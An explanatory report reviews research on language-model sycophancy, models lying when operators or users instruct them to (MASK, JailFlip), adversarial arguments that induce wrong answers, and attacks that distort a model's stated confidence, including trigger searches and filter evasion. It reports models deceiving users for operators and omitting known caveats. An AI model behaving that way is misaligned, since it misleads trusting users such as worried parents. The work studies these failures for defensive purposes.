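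How well a model recognised falsehoods was a poor predictor of how well it resisted them. Gemini judged 94.3% of its own film statements correctly, slightly more than Claude Opus 4's 93.4%, but was far easier to mislead. This is good evidence that a lack of knowledge does not explain sycophancy. However, Dutta and colleagues had no independent record of each plot, so a few of the "invented" scenes may be real.

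In one experiment, researchers chatted with 12 models about films and then asked about a scene with a reference to Hitler. They estimated that about 12% of the films contain one. On average, the models confirmed such a scene in 41% of films, and in 53% after the user insisted. For GPT-5, the figures were 46% and 68%. Claude Sonnet 4 at first confirmed a scene in only 5% of films, below the estimated 12%, so it probably denied some real references.

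Tang and colleagues' simulated user sometimes claimed that everybody already knows something, one of its seven tactics that appeal to credibility. Together, these tactics weakened the model's position on 25.6% of turns, only slightly more than plain pushback. They were less effective than emotional appeals in this test, though no study here isolates the effect of claiming consensus well.

### Why training can reward agreement

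Developers who train a chatbot on people's choices between replies often use those choices to build a preference model, which predicts the reply people would choose. They then reward the chatbot for replies that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer replies that agree with them, this process also rewards agreement.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this bias in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and fitted a statistical model to people's choices:

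P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if reply A shows more of a feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight people appear to give the feature, and σ converts the total into a probability. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of people's choices, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%. People also preferred truthful replies, other things being equal. Selecting replies more strongly with the preference model used for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

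In more recent evidence, the bias toward agreeable replies looks weaker. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply to the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a dataset from five countries. Much of this was appropriate, since people should prefer a reply that agrees with them when they are right. But for false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in the five-country data, so the bias depends a lot on who chooses and how.

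Preference data is probably one of several causes of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that even appropriate preferences could contribute, because a model trained mainly on users who are right might learn that agreement in general earns a reward. They also found that adding a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models.

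OpenAI saw a version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

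The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test before launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April. It then promised to treat problems such as deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch.

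This fits the preference-training explanation, but OpenAI called its account an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The behaviour it described was also mostly flattery and emotional validation rather than false answers to factual questions.

### Arguing a model into a wrong sum

Arithmetic is an unusually clean test of truthfulness under pressure because nobody disputes the answer to 2 + 2. In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) inserted misleading arguments into one-digit addition problems. They asked an attacking model to write arguments for a given wrong total, tried each one on a target model, and kept those that made the target give that total. The attacker needed access only to the target's replies.

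The arguments were readable English, and some were little more than numbered steps with an absurd one in the middle. They worked to some extent on every model tested, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2. GPT-4 wrote the most effective arguments, and Claude models were the most resistant. Larger versions of PaLM 2 weren't clearly more robust than smaller ones. Getting a model to give a particular wrong total was almost as easy as getting it to make any mistake, and large errors were usually easier to induce than small ones.

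Freeman and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a version of PaLM 2 to give the correct sum despite the arguments. The training helped against new arguments of the same kind and against most of the researchers' handwritten attacks. One of these attacks repeated a false result. The original model began giving that result almost immediately, while the trained one did so only once the prompt contained thousands of copies.

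The training left several problems:

- A hand-written attack in the style of a philosophical argument still worked about as well as before.
- Small changes to the end of the prompt, where it asks for the result, could make a failed attack succeed or a successful one fail.
- Using more training examples, up to 30,000, made little difference to robustness.
- Too much training damaged other abilities. After about 1,000 steps, the model became much worse at copying short strings and equations, even true ones.

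The researchers also tried having a larger model revise each answer according to written rules, one of which was to trust its own knowledge over a contradictory detail. This protected the untrained model almost as well as the training had, but it made the trained model's results worse, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Some of these errors may not have been false statements in the ordinary sense. The prompts often ended partway through a line, after an argument for the wrong total, so the model was partly completing someone else's text. Some prompts also asked for the value of a letter that the attack had just defined incorrectly. The models are also old, and current ones are far better at arithmetic. Training against one set of arguments didn't give general resistance to bad arguments, and that result has held up best.

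### When does sycophancy count as an attack?

Freeman and colleagues' arguments are attacks because someone designed them to cause errors, but a parent who insists that honey is safe usually isn't attacking anyone. Dutta and colleagues point out that people often misremember films, so an innocent user could easily ask about a scene that doesn't exist. Tang and colleagues distinguish their mistaken but sincere user from someone attempting a jailbreak.

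A model can't reliably tell a sincere user from an attacker, because both may type the same words. Irpan and colleagues, who group sycophancy with jailbreaks, used cues as mild as a user saying which answer they prefer. For measuring truthfulness, it seems right to ignore the user's motive, because the user gets the same wrong and possibly dangerous answer either way, and the biased reasoning rate (BRR) is the same.

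Intent affects how strong the pressure is likely to be. An attacker can test many arguments and keep the best, while most users give up after one or two objections. In Tang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of false facts by turn 5 when the user followed a fixed script, but on 50% when the simulated user adapted to its replies. The simulated user was instructed to be sincere, but a user who never concedes and tries a new fallacy every turn is in practice an adaptive attacker. The 25-turn figures are therefore closer to a stress test than to an estimate of how often ordinary users mislead themselves.

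The two cases can also combine. A honey seller could post replies for parents to use when a chatbot warns them about botulism. The parents would repeat the arguments sincerely, and the seller would never need to use the chatbot.

The user's intent matters most when designing defences. A filter designed to detect malicious users would miss the parent, who most needs a correct answer. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows how this gap can arise. At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress. The users who liked the new model were not malicious, and their approval helped persuade OpenAI to release it.

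## Will a model state what it believes to be false when an instruction calls for it?

In early 2025, many leading models often said things they believed to be false when instructed to. Ten well-known models lied on 27% to 63% of examples in MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it believes. When researchers asked GPT-4.1 for wrong answers to safety questions, its accuracy fell from 94% to 19%. The best models now lie on about 4% of MASK examples, though Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one of its newest models had become less honest.

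An instruction to answer falsely, like the honey seller's, should change the model's statement (S) but not its belief (B). Whether anyone is deceived depends on who wrote the instruction and who reads the answer.

### How MASK identifies a lie

Ren and colleagues built MASK from 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each example has a proposition with one detail left open, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. An example about honey would work like this:

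1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. It might cast the model as a sales assistant for a honey company, then have a customer ask about a six-month-old.
2. The researchers separately ask the model, with no pressure, whether a six-month-old may have honey. They ask three times, and add two related questions if the proposition has a yes/no answer. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter.
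3. A second model reads the replies and records which answer each one commits to. A reply such as "some people say it's fine" commits to neither.
4. A program compares S with B. If the two differ, the model has lied.

The honesty score is then:

honesty score = 1 − P(lie).

Evasive replies therefore count in the model's favour, as do cases where it has no clear belief. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result on 86.4%. They also followed GPT-4o's replies with a question that removed the pressure to lie and let it admit to lying earlier. Its answers matched the automatic labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

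People wrote the pressure prompts, because automatically generated ones were poor and too similar to each other. The Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, run by the company that helped build the benchmark, uses the 500 private examples and divides them into six types:

| Type | Share | What the prompt does |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied facts | 27% | Gives the model facts privately and encourages it to tell the user something else |
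| Known facts | 20.6% | Creates a situation that favours misreporting a well-known fact |
| Continuations | 20.6% | Asks the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods |
| Disinformation | 12.4% | Asks the model to produce misinformation |
| Doubling down | 11% | Tests whether the model repeats a falsehood it has already told |
| Fabricated statistics | 8.4% | Encourages the model to invent or alter numbers |

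Ren and colleagues removed prompts from MASK that explicitly told the model to lie, but some of the remaining prompts directly ask for a position the model doesn't hold. Scale Labs puts the share of these requests at 15% to 25% for most prompt types and about half for disinformation. MASK therefore measures a mixture of obedience to instructions and response to incentives.

The prompt writers tested their prompts on 2024 models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and prompts were selected only if they had produced a deceptive response. The resulting rates are useful for comparing models but are weak evidence of how often models lie in ordinary use.

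### How often the models lied

Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. The table shows the ten in their main comparison, plus one very small model:

| Model | Lied | Stated its belief | Evaded or had no clear belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 20.8% | 25.7% |
| o3-mini | 48.6% | 19.6% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% | 20.7% | 30.9% |
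| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9% | 24.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% | 27.7% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% |

The last column changes the ranking considerably. Llama 3.1 405B lied about as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it stated its belief less than half as often. Llama 3.2 1B has the best honesty score in the table because it seldom both held a clear belief and committed to an answer. When it did both, it lied roughly half the time.

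This also affects the correlations with training compute mentioned earlier (87% for accuracy and −60% for honesty, across 27 models). Small models know less, so they have fewer beliefs to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model had no belief, the correlation between compute and honesty was weaker but still negative.

They also ran each prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied at least once. On this stricter measure, with the same examples left out, they found no correlation between compute and honesty. The claim that larger models are less honest is therefore less certain than the −60% suggests. The results show more clearly that greater knowledge didn't make the models more honest.

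The repeated runs also indicate that lying depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of examples in a single run and on 63.0% at least once in ten. If every example had the same independent 44.5% chance of producing a lie, the second figure would be almost 100%:

1 − (1 − 0.445)¹⁰ ≈ 0.997.

Some prompts must therefore almost never produce a lie, while others produce one nearly every time. An attacker who finds one of the latter can expect it to keep working.

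Ren and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes, some of which were honest or dishonest acts, such as returning a lost wallet or hiding a product's defect. Models whose choices placed a higher value on the honest acts tended to lie less, with a correlation of about −52% when all examples were included. This suggests that models weigh honesty against other goals, such as doing the job described in the prompt.

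### Scores since 2025

The best MASK scores rose quickly and then levelled off. The top honesty score on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard had already reached 96.1% by September 2025 and is now 96.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95.3%. Many models score far lower, including Llama 4 Maverick at 49.7% and Mistral Medium 3 at 42.6%.

A model that scores 96% lies on 4% of examples, but it could state its belief on only about two-thirds. Scale Labs reports that models evaded or had no clear belief on about 25% to 35% of examples, all of which count towards the score.

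*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent replication from June 2026, adds seven newer models to the original comparison. It reports that most of them still follow the old pattern of high accuracy and low honesty. Two are far more honest than their training compute would predict, and are also among the most accurate. Highly capable models can evidently be honest under pressure, so training choices are a more likely explanation than scale for differences in honesty.

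Anthropic's results support the same conclusion, because scores have risen and fallen between its models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's April 2026 summary of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview.

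Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts that steered Mythos 5.1 towards a conspiracy theory, such as a faked moon landing or pyramids built by aliens. The model was more likely to go along with the theory in these cases, even though it identified the claim as false in its written reasoning. It judged the requested reply to be "low-harm". This is unusually direct evidence that an instruction changed S but not B.

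In Anthropic's separate behavioural tests, Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic and somewhat more honest than its predecessors. A model can therefore become better at resisting users' opinions while becoming more willing to say false things for an operator. Mythos 5.1 also gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It may be more willing to say false things for operators and to respond badly to harmful requests because it is more obedient in general, but one model is too little evidence to establish that.

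The "low-harm" judgement would be a poor safeguard when the question is whether babies can safely eat honey. Most babies who eat a spoonful will be fine, so a model could wrongly judge a false "yes" to be harmless.

The scores for xAI's Grok models are harder to compare. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the 2025 coding model Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, although xAI had set itself a limit of 50%. The company replied that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

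xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced lying. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a penalty during training for undesirable behaviour, with another model judging how severe it is, but measures honesty on a modified version of MASK. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a version called "MASK-Rectified". Results on these versions may not be comparable with scores on the original.

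High scores also don't show that the newer models would resist new prompts. The prompts on both the public and private lists were written with older models in mind, while an adaptive attacker would write prompts against the current model. MASK misses some deception as well. Ren and colleagues point out that it counts lies of omission as evasion, even though omissions can mislead the reader.

Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In some conversations flagged by Anthropic's monitoring, mostly from an early version, the model's internal activity appeared to represent a caveat as important, but the reply left it out. A honey seller's assistant could similarly praise honey's vitamins and never mention botulism, and MASK would not count the omission as a lie.

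### Asking outright for a wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues tested a much blunter instruction in June 2025. Their attack, JailFlip, asks a model to give the wrong answer to a harmless-looking question whose wrong answer would be dangerous. They place it on a map of risks with two dimensions, how harmful the question looks and whether the answer is factual:

| | Harmful-looking question | Harmless-looking question |
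|---|---|---|
| **Factual answer** | A jailbreak ends here | The model starts here |
| **No factual answer** | The model starts here | JailFlip ends here |

The two attacks move the model in opposite directions on the map. A jailbreak gets a model to give factual content it was withholding, whereas JailFlip replaces factual content with a falsehood. But the map doesn't fit the honey leaflet from earlier well. The request is harmful and a successful reply is false, so it belongs in the bottom-left corner, the same place as a model that has resisted a jailbreak.

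To build their benchmark, Zhou and colleagues took topics from existing collections of exam questions, common misconceptions and harmful requests. They wrote 30 questions per topic and kept the 413 that fit, which covered 22 topics. Each question has a "yes" and a "no" version, and each version appears in its original wording and in seven variations: slang, a long context, compact wording, typos, an instruction, Chinese and German. This gives 413 × 2 × 8 = 6,608 items.

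Some questions fit the design poorly. One asks whether sinking a car in water would destroy DNA evidence after a crime, which does not look harmless. Another asks whether it is acceptable to discipline a child with a belt, which is a moral question as well as a factual one.

The researchers compared three conditions. They asked each question plainly, then added a simple request for a wrong but plausible answer. In the third condition, they gave the model strict rules that identified the correct answer, required the opposite and banned any disclaimer. Accuracy, averaged over all topics and wordings, was as follows:

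| Model | Plain question | Simple request | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.1% | 78.0% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.6% | 55.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 90.3% | 45.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.4% | 59.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8% | 18.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.8% | 17.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 45.9% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.4% | 56.9% | 0% |
| Qwen Plus | 92.1% | 19.5% | 0.02% |
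| Qwen Turbo | 81.1% | 66.5% | 0% |

Ignorance can't explain the results in the last column, because the rules given to the model included the right answer. Greater capability also didn't stop models from complying with the simple request. GPT-4.1 knew more of the answers than Claude 3 Haiku but gave far fewer of them when asked not to, as we would expect from a model that follows instructions well.

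A model can have near-zero accuracy without giving a convincing falsehood every time. Zhou and colleagues had another model judge whether each reply was false, plausible and likely to cause harm if someone acted on it. With the original wordings, strict rules produced such replies on 99.8% of questions for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 93.7% for Claude 3 Haiku, but only 65.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o almost never answered the remaining third correctly either, so it probably refused or gave a weak reply.

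GPT-4o's resistance also varied by topic. Under the strict rules, it gave convincing falsehoods on 86.5% of nutrition questions and 63.2% of health questions, compared with 32.1% for self-harm and 29.9% for sexual crimes. Both Claude models were also least vulnerable on self-harm and sexual crimes, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gave convincing falsehoods on at least 99% of questions in every topic. Refusal training may therefore protect some models from stating falsehoods about subjects that sound dangerous. It would offer little protection on the honey question, which is about nutrition.

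The results for the simple request are less reliable because the two measures conflict. Gemini 1.5 Flash was scored as answering 45% of questions correctly, yet the judge found a convincing falsehood in about 93% of its replies. This could happen if many replies combined a correct "yes" or "no" with a false explanation, or if the judge made many mistakes. The accuracy figures alone may therefore understate how much misleading text the simple request produced.

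One table in the paper also appears to be mislabelled. According to its first row, when asked plainly, GPT-4o gave convincing falsehoods on 74% of questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash on 77% and Claude 3 Haiku on 31%. But the Gemini and Claude figures match those given elsewhere for the simple request, and GPT-4o answered 97% of the original questions correctly when asked plainly. The row almost certainly reports the simple request, so it isn't evidence that these models usually give dangerous answers to ordinary questions.

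These questions passed a harmful-input filter more easily than typical jailbreak prompts did, partly because the filter, a language model, had instructions to judge only the phrasing and ignore possible consequences. The instructions used one of the benchmark's questions as an example of a benign input.

The test seems to have included the questions but not the request for a false answer, which would have been an obvious warning sign. The result matters more when the instruction is hidden in a system prompt, because a filter that checks only users' messages would then receive only a parent's innocent question about honey.

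### Who is deceived by a requested falsehood?

The main objection to JailFlip is that people who ask for a wrong answer aren't deceived when they get one. Under the strict rules, whoever wrote the prompt already knew the right answer. A model that complies is doing much the same thing as one that writes wrong options for a quiz, and refusing would make it less useful without informing anyone. The fall to near-zero accuracy is therefore good evidence that models follow the instruction, but only weak evidence that they are dishonest.

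The objection fails when someone else reads the answer without seeing the instruction:

| Who asks for the falsehood | Who reads it | Is anyone deceived? | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who wants a wrong answer | The same user | No | JailFlip |
| An operator, in a hidden system prompt | A user who asks in good faith | Yes | MASK's supplied facts |
| A user who plans to publish it | The public | Yes, once published | MASK's disinformation prompts |
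| A user with a false draft to continue | Depends on how the user uses it | Sometimes | MASK's continuations |

Zhou and colleagues have the second case in mind, since their attacker may tamper with the system prompt, and they also worry that people will share the false explanations. In their experiments, however, the instruction and the question were part of the same prompt, so little in it suggested that a false answer would mislead anyone. If the instruction came from the operator and the question from a worried parent, a model might resist more because of the parent or obey more readily because of the operator, and the JailFlip experiments don't show which.

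Zhou and colleagues also had two small open models continue a false opening statement, and they wrote a convincing false explanation 86% and 99% of the time. This is even further from deception, since the models were completing someone else's statement.

MASK provides better evidence about operators. In its largest category, the system prompt gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something different. For example, a honey seller's prompt might include reports of infant botulism that the company has received, along with an instruction to reassure customers. Ren and colleagues found that no category accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies, so models were evidently willing to mislead users when a system prompt encouraged it. The researchers didn't ask neutral questions in this category, and instead assumed that the model believed the facts in the prompt.

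The word "lie" fits some of MASK's other categories better than the rest. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and didn't check whether the model had that intent. A model that reassures a customer is making a claim to that customer, while one that continues a user's draft may only be writing in the user's voice. An overall MASK score combines these cases. It can show that a model will contradict its beliefs under pressure, but only the results by category can show how often it would do so to a user who trusts it.

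Two studies of health misinformation examine users who request falsehoods that could mislead others, rather than hidden instructions in health chatbots, whose answers patients often can't check. In *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025) used GPT-3.5 to write attacks about vaccines, colloidal silver and the COVID-19 pandemic. They collected 109 attacks that worked in development, then ran each one three times on GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted an attack as successful if it produced any explicit misinformation, such as a social media post that recommends colloidal silver for babies.

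The largest group of attacks, 32 of the 109, used alternate realities or perspectives. A reply may be true within such a story and mislead only when someone posts it as fact. Another 31 attacks cited supposed research, experts or leaked documents, which could change what the model believes. Hussain and colleagues therefore studied more kinds of failure than lying on instruction, and their attacks are jailbreaks as well as attempts to produce falsehoods.

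*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* reports a test of six consumer chatbots on requests for health disinformation. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial vulnerabilities. In JailFlip, by contrast, Claude and GPT models almost never gave the right answer under strict rules. The difference probably has several causes. The chatbots may have been newer models with extra safeguards, and a request for health disinformation is much easier to recognise as harmful than a request for a wrong answer to one question.

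That result gives some reason to hope that models would also resist a malicious operator. The model can still see an instruction hidden from the user, and a model that refuses to write health disinformation could recognise an instruction to give it to patients. But neither study tested this, because in both the person typing the request wanted the falsehood. A direct test would put the instruction in the system prompt, have a patient ask an ordinary question, and count refusals separately from false answers. It would also vary how harmful the instruction sounds, since an operator selling honey could ask the assistant to be positive about the product without mentioning disinformation.

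## Can an attack corrupt how confident a model says it is?

An attack can change how confident a model says it is, but the average effect in tests so far is much smaller than the largest reported effects. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) report that attacks reduced confidence by up to 30% and changed up to 100% of correct answers. In most of their experiments, average confidence fell by less than ten percentage points.

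Their attacks make a model sound less sure. Making a model sound sure of a false answer would probably be worse. Some inputs leave models overconfident, although most of the evidence comes from models' internal probabilities rather than the confidence they state.

### Measuring calibration

If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

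ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

Here n is the total number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. The Brier score works on single answers instead. If cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)².

Lower is better on both measures. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about feeding babies. It gets 45 of the 50 easy ones right and 30 of the 50 hard ones, so its accuracy is 75%. An attack that changes only its stated confidence leaves that accuracy alone:

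| | Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 60% | 75% | 0 | 0.165 |
| Attack lowers every figure by 30 points | 60% | 30% | 45% | 0.30 | 0.255 |
| Attack swaps the two figures | 60% | 90% | 75% | 0.30 | 0.255 |
| Attack makes every figure the same | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.188 |

In the second row, for example, the ECE is ½ × |0.9 − 0.6| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.3| = 0.30. The swap does as much damage by both measures, but someone who checked only the average confidence would miss it. Neither measure shows whether the model has become too sure or too unsure. In the last row, the ECE is still perfect even though the model's confidence no longer helps a parent tell which answers to check, while the Brier score gets worse.

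### The first attacks targeted probabilities

Researchers attacked the probabilities that neural networks assign to their outputs before they attacked confidence stated in words. Obadinma and Zhu's history cites a 2021 paper by Galil and El-Yaniv on disrupting a network's uncertainty estimates without harming its accuracy. Emde and colleagues later looked for mathematical guarantees limiting how much an attack could damage calibration. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues attacked uncertainty estimates computed from the probabilities of a language model's output tokens.

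An attack in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) comes close to the swap in the table. It targets models that answer questions about images, lowering their confidence in correct answers and raising it in wrong ones. The paper measures the damage with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the model's confidence is uninformative.

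An attacker who knows which answers are correct can almost completely reverse how the model's confidence ranks them. A real attacker usually doesn't know, but can lower the model's confidence where it was high and raise it where it was low. This works because the original confidence was informative about which answers were correct. The simpler attack brought AUROC down to between 0.26 and 0.46 in every combination tested, which means the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones.

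Many commercial models don't expose their internal probabilities, so developers who want a confidence level often have to ask the model to state one in its reply. An attacker can target that number.

### How to attack a stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu search for an altered input x′ that makes the model state the lowest confidence C while staying similar to the original input x:

minimise C(x′), subject to similarity(x, x′) > 0.8.

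The attacks record when the answer changes and stop searching at that point, though they don't aim for wrong answers. The similarity test compares numerical representations of the original and altered texts, which is too lenient to ensure that they mean the same thing. One of the attacks can delete words, so some of the changed answers may be reasonable replies to a changed question.

An attacker can alter the user's question, the system prompt that explains how to answer, or a worked example that shows the model how to reply. In the last two cases, the user can type an ordinary question and still get a distorted confidence level. For example, a developer might unknowingly take worked examples from a database that someone has tampered with.

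The researchers asked for confidence in four ways:

| Way of asking | What happens |
|---|---|
| Direct | The model gives an answer and a percentage |
| Step by step | The model reasons first, then gives an answer and a percentage |
| Rating each step | The model gives a percentage for every step and for the final answer, and the researchers take the geometric mean |
| Repeated answers | The model reasons and answers three times, and the researchers take the commonest answer and the average percentage |

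Four of the attacks alter the words already in the prompt. Two first find the words whose removal lowers confidence the most, then replace them with synonyms or misspell them. The other two make random edits, either typos or word changes that include synonyms, swaps and deletions. All four need a new search for each text they alter.

A trigger is a fixed string of words that the attacker adds to the system prompt to lower the model's confidence. It takes more work to find, but the attacker can reuse it on many different questions. The search starts with random words related to uncertainty, tests them on sample questions, then repeatedly recombines the most effective strings and makes some random changes. A second version uses GPT-4 to help produce more natural text. Both versions need access only to the model's replies.

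### What the attacks achieved

Most of the tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers took 200 questions each from TruthfulQA, MedMCQA (medical entrance exam questions), and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning).

The synonym attack on the question lowered average confidence by 5.8 points, and random word edits to the question lowered it by 7.6. The averages are fairly small because most prompts showed no drop. Confidence fell on 29% of prompts with synonyms and 43% with random word edits, and the average fall on those prompts was about 18 points. In less extensive tests, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B lost just under 5 points with random word edits. These models are far behind the best models of late 2026, so it is unclear how well the same attacks would work now.

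Random word edits lowered confidence most when they were made to the system prompt. With the direct and step-by-step ways of asking for confidence, the drop was about 11 points for edits to the system prompt, 9 for the worked example and 5 for the question. Asking the model to rate each step was the most vulnerable method. On StrategyQA, random word edits to the question lowered GPT-3.5's confidence from 85.5% to 66.9% when it rated each step, but by only about one point when it gave a figure directly.

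For triggers, the researchers ran a useful control in which they added random words about confidence. These are the averages across the three datasets and four ways of asking:

| Text added to the system prompt | Llama 3 8B: fall in confidence | Llama 3 8B: correct answers changed | GPT-3.5: fall in confidence | GPT-3.5: correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 points | 45.2% | 0.8 points | 5.9% |
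| Trigger | 10.3 points | 55.9% | 1.6 points | 6.9% |
| More natural trigger | 3.4 points | 7.2% | 6.7 points | 6.5% |

The triggers clearly lowered Llama's confidence more than random words did. But random words alone changed almost half of its correct answers, so the search for triggers contributed little to their success at changing answers.

The "up to 30%" figure comes from a single case, in which Llama 3 8B's stated confidence fell 29.5 points when it answered TruthfulQA step by step with a trigger in its prompt. All of its correct answers changed too, which is one source of the "up to 100%" figure. However, the published percentages correspond to only 11 correct answers out of 200 before the attack, when guessing among four options would get about 50 right. In the test of more natural triggers, the percentages for the same model, dataset and way of asking correspond to 151 correct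 answers. The program that read the replies may have missed many answers in the first test, or the 400-token limit may have cut them off. Either way, the most extreme result is weak evidence about how vulnerable models are.

Stated confidence can also help an attacker who cares only about the answer. Across all attacks that randomly edited words in the question, 42% of correct answers changed, even though only the model's stated confidence guided the search. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) similarly warns that better calibration, which can strengthen safety mechanisms, may also give attackers useful information.

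### Defences borrowed from jailbreaks

Obadinma and Zhu tested four defences against the more natural triggers, and none worked well. Two of them try to break the attack by altering the prompt before the model reads it. One paraphrases the prompt, and the other, SmoothLLM, makes random changes to it.

SmoothLLM also changed Llama 3 8B's stated confidence on 72% to 100% of prompts that contained no trigger, depending on the dataset and how the model was asked. Paraphrasing changed it on 34% to 92% of these prompts.

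Paraphrasing could also lower confidence far more than the attack did. On MedMCQA with direct answers, the trigger alone lowered average confidence by less than one point. After paraphrasing, confidence on the prompts with the trigger was 34.5 points below the original level. Paraphrasing may have garbled the instructions for stating confidence and led the model to leave out the figure, which the researchers then recorded as if the model were guessing.

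The other two defences, a perplexity filter and the prompt-screening tool LLM-Guard, try to detect and block suspicious prompts. The perplexity filter looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability. In most cases, both defences let through more than half of the prompts on which the attack had lowered confidence. This isn't surprising, since the triggers were designed to read naturally and contain no harmful request.

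### Making a model too sure

The harm from a distorted confidence level depends on how people use it. Obadinma and Zhu describe a lawyer who reads only the past cases that a model rates as relevant with high confidence. An attacker could hide an important case by lowering the model's confidence that it is relevant. The researchers also cite an experiment in which a few correct answers given with low confidence reduced users' trust and harmed their later performance.

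Overconfidence is more dangerous when low confidence would have prompted someone to check. Obadinma and Zhu didn't test attacks that raise confidence. They argue that models already state high confidence, which leaves less room to raise it. GPT-3.5's average was often above 90%. But an attacker who can change the answer may not need to raise the confidence. On AdvGLUE's altered prompts, accuracy fell and the models were often wrong, but their stated confidence fell by at most 5%.

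Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) provide more detailed evidence in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*. They asked three open models with seven or eight billion parameters to judge whether news articles were real or fake, and measured confidence from the models' output probabilities. The attack rewrote fake articles in the style of CNN or the New York Times, and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer or The Sun.

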